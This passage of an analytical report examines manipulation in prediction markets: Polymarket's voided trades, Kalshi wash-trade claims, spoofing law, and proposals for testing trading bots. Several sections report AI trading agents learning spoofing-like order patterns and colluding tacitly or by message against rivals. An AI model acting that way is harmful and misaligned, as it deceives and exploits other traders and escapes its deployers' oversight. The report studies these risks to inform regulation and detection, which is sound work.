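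A dispute over trades on Kalshi shows how ambiguous trading patterns can be, though it concerned perpetual futures, which are bets on a cryptocurrency's price with no expiry date, rather than event contracts. The Defiant's *One Size Dominates Kalshi's ETH Perp Volume* (2026) examined 120,000 trades and found that those of one repeating dollar size made up 63% of the value. Kalshi (2026) denied that the trades singled out on social media were wash trades. It said hundreds of separate traders had profited from one slow market maker, whom the exchange paid to keep orders in the book. An outsider could not check this, because it depends on who was behind each trade.

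### Trades that disappear

Polymarket has had a problem that partly resembles spoofing. Its order book matches a buyer and a seller and reports the trade immediately, but the money and contracts change hands on the blockchain a little later. In *The Ghosts of Polymarket*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe how traders used this delay to void trades they had already made.

Suppose that in the last seconds of a five-minute contract, a trader bets that bitcoin will rise. The exchange reports the trade, and then bitcoin closes lower. Before the trade settles, the trader invalidates the order, for example by emptying the wallet meant to pay for it. If bitcoin had closed higher, the trader would have let the trade settle and collected the winnings.

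Shen and colleagues found about two million failed settlements in the year to August 2026 and attributed 994,196 of them to deliberate cancellation. The traders who cancelled avoided net losses of $103.7 million. *Ghost-Filled Orders* (2026), which covers two especially suspicious patterns, puts the avoided losses at over $61 million and finds that a single party dominated 77% of the clusters of voided orders.

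Some of these traders also targeted arbitrage bots. A bot that buys YES at 46 cents and NO at 51 appears to have locked in a profit, but if the seller of the NO contracts voids that trade, the bot is left with an unhedged bet on YES. As in spoofing, the victim acts on something in the market that then disappears. But a spoofer never wants the large order to trade, while these traders were often willing to let the trade settle if their bet won.

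The traders used 37 variants of the technique and adapted as Polymarket patched its system. That shows persistence and technical skill, but either a learning program or a person rewriting a script could have produced the variants.

### Official cases, and what records cannot show

On July 31, 2026, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures and event contracts, settled its first case of alleged manipulation in a prediction market. The CFTC found that former congressman George Santos had traded a contract on whether he would attend the State of the Union address while making misleading public statements to move the price (Akin Gump, *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading*, 2026). Santos agreed to give up about $17,500 in profit, pay a penalty of the same size and stay off registered exchanges for three years.

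The case was about a person's words and involved no spoofing. The CFTC's recent spoofing cases come from other markets. In May 2026, for example, a trader agreed to pay $200,000 over alleged spoofing in Treasury futures without admitting or denying the allegation, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Trader to Pay CFTC $200,000 Over Alleged Spoofing* (2026).

No exchange or regulator appears to have brought a public case of order-book spoofing or coordinated quoting on an event market. No one has publicly traced either behavior, or wash trading, to a learning agent there. This is weak evidence that such conduct doesn't happen, because outsiders have little chance of seeing it. Kalshi's public trade report contains no user identifiers, according to *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026), and Polymarket's feed does not show who cancelled an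 order.

An exchange with complete records still could not identify a learning agent from its orders, because a hand-written spoofing script, a prompted model and a program trained on profits can all place the same bids and cancel them at the same times. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) makes a similar point about insider trading, that statistics can flag unusual trades but cannot establish what a particular trader knew.

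An investigator would need the bot's code, prompts, reward function and training history, and ideally a working copy to test. The CFTC can demand these. Its chairman, Michael Selig, says the agency already feeds trading data into AI tools to decide whom to investigate or subpoena, according to Ars Technica's *The US is betting on AI to catch insider trading* (2026).

### Spoofing and the intent to cancel

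The Commodity Exchange Act defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades. Under the CFTC's 2013 guidance, recklessness is not enough. A trader who cancels because the market has moved has not spoofed, even if the cancelled order misled others.

A spoofer who uses a program can still be convicted. Michael Coscia, whose conviction led to the appeals court ruling quoted in the first section, used one. But he had asked a programmer to build it, and the programmer testified that the large orders were meant as a decoy. A developer who rewards a trading agent only for profit gives no such instruction, yet Byrd's experiment suggests that the agent can still learn a spoofing-like pattern.

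Courts would then have to look for intent in what people did afterwards. If the developer saw the pattern in the logs, understood why it was profitable and kept the bot running, a prosecutor could argue that the developer had adopted the plan. This reading of the statute seems reasonable, though no court appears to have ruled on a learned pattern. If the developer never looked at the logs, the spoofing ban probably does not apply.

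A second rule may cover that gap. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that CFTC Rule 180.1 prohibits intentional or reckless fraud and deception in event contracts. The CFTC has used this rule against spoofers. By inference, a firm might be reckless if it knew that bots trained for profit could learn to spoof, let its bot place large orders and cancel them quickly, and ran no checks. The rule would be much harder to apply to a hobbyist who had never heard of the problem.

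Official statements in 2026 applied existing law to event contracts without changing the test. In a February advisory, the CFTC's enforcement staff said the agency could pursue spoofing, among other practices, on registered exchanges (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The advisory's text, reproduced by the news service Mondo Visione, also covers wash sales and prearranged trades. In August, a CFTC advisory committee discussed AI in derivatives markets in one session and prediction markets in another, according to Levin and colleagues, but such a committee can only make recommendations.

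The CFTC also proposed new rules for prediction markets in 2026. Davis-Diver (2026) argues in *The CFTC’s Word Games Legalizing Gambling* that the proposal contradicts the statute. The objection is about which contracts should exist. None of these steps appears to create a separate intent standard for AI agents.

Kalshi's own rules use broader language. The *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action* (2026) in the Santos case cites a ban on activity that "is intended to, or has the effect of, manipulating the market". Read alone, this would cover a bot whose developer did not intend any manipulation. But the rule also refers to manipulation "in violation of" the Commodity Exchange Act, which may mean that intent is still required. Kalshi did not have to resolve this in the Santos case because it found that Santos had acted intentionally. It imposed a penalty of $71,356, about four times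 the profit it calculated, and a permanent suspension.

The spoofing ban also applies only to trading on exchanges registered with the CFTC, such as Kalshi. Polymarket's main crypto platform was offshore and unlicensed as of May 2026, though Selig promised action against people in the US who reach it through private networks. Much of the evidence about thin event markets comes from this platform, where the ban is harder to apply.

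### Collusion without an agreement

US antitrust law has a similar gap. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and courts do not treat parallel behavior alone as a conspiracy. If two firms' bots independently learn to punish each other for trading heavily, the firms have not made an agreement. EU competition law also covers looser "concerted practices", but these still require some form of contact, and firms may adapt independently to what rivals do.

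The firms' own conduct could amount to an agreement, for instance if they arranged to use the same bot with the same settings. Bots that exchange messages are a harder case, because a court would have to decide whether a proposal that nobody at either firm wrote or read counts as the firms' own communication. In Tran and Yu's study, most messages between the prompted traders proposed acting together.

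If one firm owns all the bots, antitrust law mostly does not apply, because a firm cannot conspire with itself. The rules against wash sales still apply when those bots trade with one another. But if the bots only hold back or quote wide spreads, there is no sham trade to prosecute, and a monopolisation claim would require substantial power over a market. Coordination among bots with one owner may be the most likely kind in a very thin contract, since one operator can easily run many wallets.

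In an interview for *‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised* (Rogelberg, 2025), Goldstein says regulators have looked for communication because they believed people could not sustain collusion without it. He argues that this approach does not suit algorithms, because learning programs can sustain collusion without communicating.

Michael Clements, an official at the US Government Accountability Office, points out in the same article that regulators have often managed to apply existing rules to AI, as in lending, where the same rules apply whether a bank decides by software or on paper. That works when a rule concerns the decision itself. But when a regulator has to prove an agreement, replacing people with learning programs can mean there is no agreement to prove.

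### Judging bots by their results

One response is for regulators to penalise any trader whose orders repeatedly mislead others, or any group of bots that earns more than competition would allow, regardless of intent.

The main objection is that honest market makers can place and cancel the same orders as a spoofer. If spoofing is rare, even an accurate test would flag mostly innocent people. Suppose one sequence of orders in 10,000 is spoofing, and a test flags every spoofing sequence and 1% of honest ones. About 100 of every 101 flagged sequences would then be honest.

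A rule on excess profits would be even harder to apply, because nobody knows the competitive spread for most event contracts. A maker facing well-informed traders has to quote a wide spread to break even. In a thin contract with two makers, a regulator could easily mistake such caution for collusion, and makers who feared a fine might stop quoting.

European law takes a partial step in this direction. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, orders that give false or misleading signals about supply or demand can count as manipulation even if nobody intended them to, so a developer in a covered market could not escape liability simply by saying that the bot learned the pattern by itself. Traders have a defence if they can show that they had legitimate reasons and followed accepted market practice, which would protect a market maker that cancelled orders because of news.

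### Making deployers test their bots

Another approach is to hold whoever deploys a bot responsible for harm they could have foreseen and prevented. This avoids having to attribute intent to a program. A firm that tested its bot and monitored it in use could defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable steps.

EU rules already impose such duties on investment firms. A firm must test a trading algorithm before using it and after any substantial change, monitor it in real time, be able to cancel all its orders at once, and run automated surveillance for possible manipulation. These rules apply to an event contract only if it counts as a financial instrument, and some European countries treat such contracts as gambling.

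US rules place more of the burden on exchanges. In 2020, the CFTC withdrew a proposal to regulate algorithmic traders directly and instead required exchanges to guard against disruption from electronic trading. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* notes that exchanges have their own duty to monitor trading in event contracts.

A duty to test bots helps only if the tests can detect spoofing and collusion. Replaying recorded prices is not enough to reveal spoofing. The test needs simulated traders that respond to the order book, and it should compare the bot's behavior with and without them. For collusion, the tester could force one bot to trade more heavily and see whether its rivals punish it, as Tran and Yu did. Bots that keep learning are a further problem, because each update changes the program that the firm tested.

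*The Agentic Regulator* proposes four layers of oversight. Software beside each model would block bad behavior within milliseconds, and systems run by the firm would enforce its policies. Agents run by regulators would compare anonymised data from many firms, and independent auditors would check the rest. The regulators' layer matters most for tacit collusion, because no firm can inspect its rivals' bots. But the proposal assumes that the bots belong to financial firms that can maintain such systems. The traders who voided Polymarket trades mass-produced disposable wallets, and a duty on deployers can't be enforced until someone identifies the deployer.

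A duty to test seems better suited to spoofing than to collusion. A developer can discover in a simulation that a bot places large bids it has no use for, but it is much harder to foresee how the bot will behave with unknown rivals.

### Changing the market instead

Exchanges can also make manipulation less profitable, whether a person or a bot attempts it. There is little evidence from event markets, and some familiar remedies may work badly there.

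Exchanges could require every order to stay in the book for a minimum time. If the minimum were 30 seconds, there would be a 99.5% chance that at least one sell order for Apple shares arrives while a fake bid is displayed, at the arrival rate given earlier. In a contract that receives one sell order an hour on average, the chance would be 0.8%. The rule would deter spoofers least in the thinnest markets, and it would prevent honest market makers from withdrawing their orders when news breaks.

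A charge for cancelling orders would fall on market makers as well as spoofers. At a tenth of a cent per contract, the spoofer in the first section would pay 2 dollars to cancel 2,000 contracts, more than the 1.50 dollars gained. But a maker who offers 100 contracts on each side and changes both quotes 20 times an hour would pay 4 dollars an hour. Makers would probably respond by widening their spreads, and wide spreads helped the spoofer in Gu and colleagues' simulations.

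Those simulations suggest paying market makers to keep their bids and asks close together. In an example Kalshi gives for its perpetual futures, a firm might receive $100,000 a month for keeping bids and asks of at least $5,000 in the book, no more than 0.1% apart, for 95% of every hour. A smaller program could steady a thin event contract. But such payments also reward people for displaying orders they don't want filled. Shen and colleagues found that traders on Polymarket used voided trades to exploit its liquidity rewards.

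Orders therefore need to be binding. In April 2026, Polymarket removed the order counter that some traders had been using to void their trades. Six days later, failed settlements peaked at 24.3% of attempts in one hour, because traders could still void trades in other ways. Later changes reduced the problem but did not end it, and Shen and colleagues argue that it will persist as long as the exchange reports trades before they are final.

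Exchanges can also decline to list contracts that are too easy to manipulate. *CFTC Staff Say Mention Markets Are Presumptively Open to Manipulation* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that in September 2026, CFTC staff told exchanges to make a stronger case before listing contracts on whether someone will say a particular word or attend an event. This addresses manipulation by people who control the outcome, but not misleading orders in the contracts that remain.

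Heavily traded contracts need protection too, because they offer manipulators a larger potential profit, even though they cost more to move than thinly traded ones. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) examines Polymarket's short-term cryptocurrency contracts, where daily volume reached $30–40 million by March 2026, and finds signs of manipulation concentrated in bitcoin, the most heavily traded coin.
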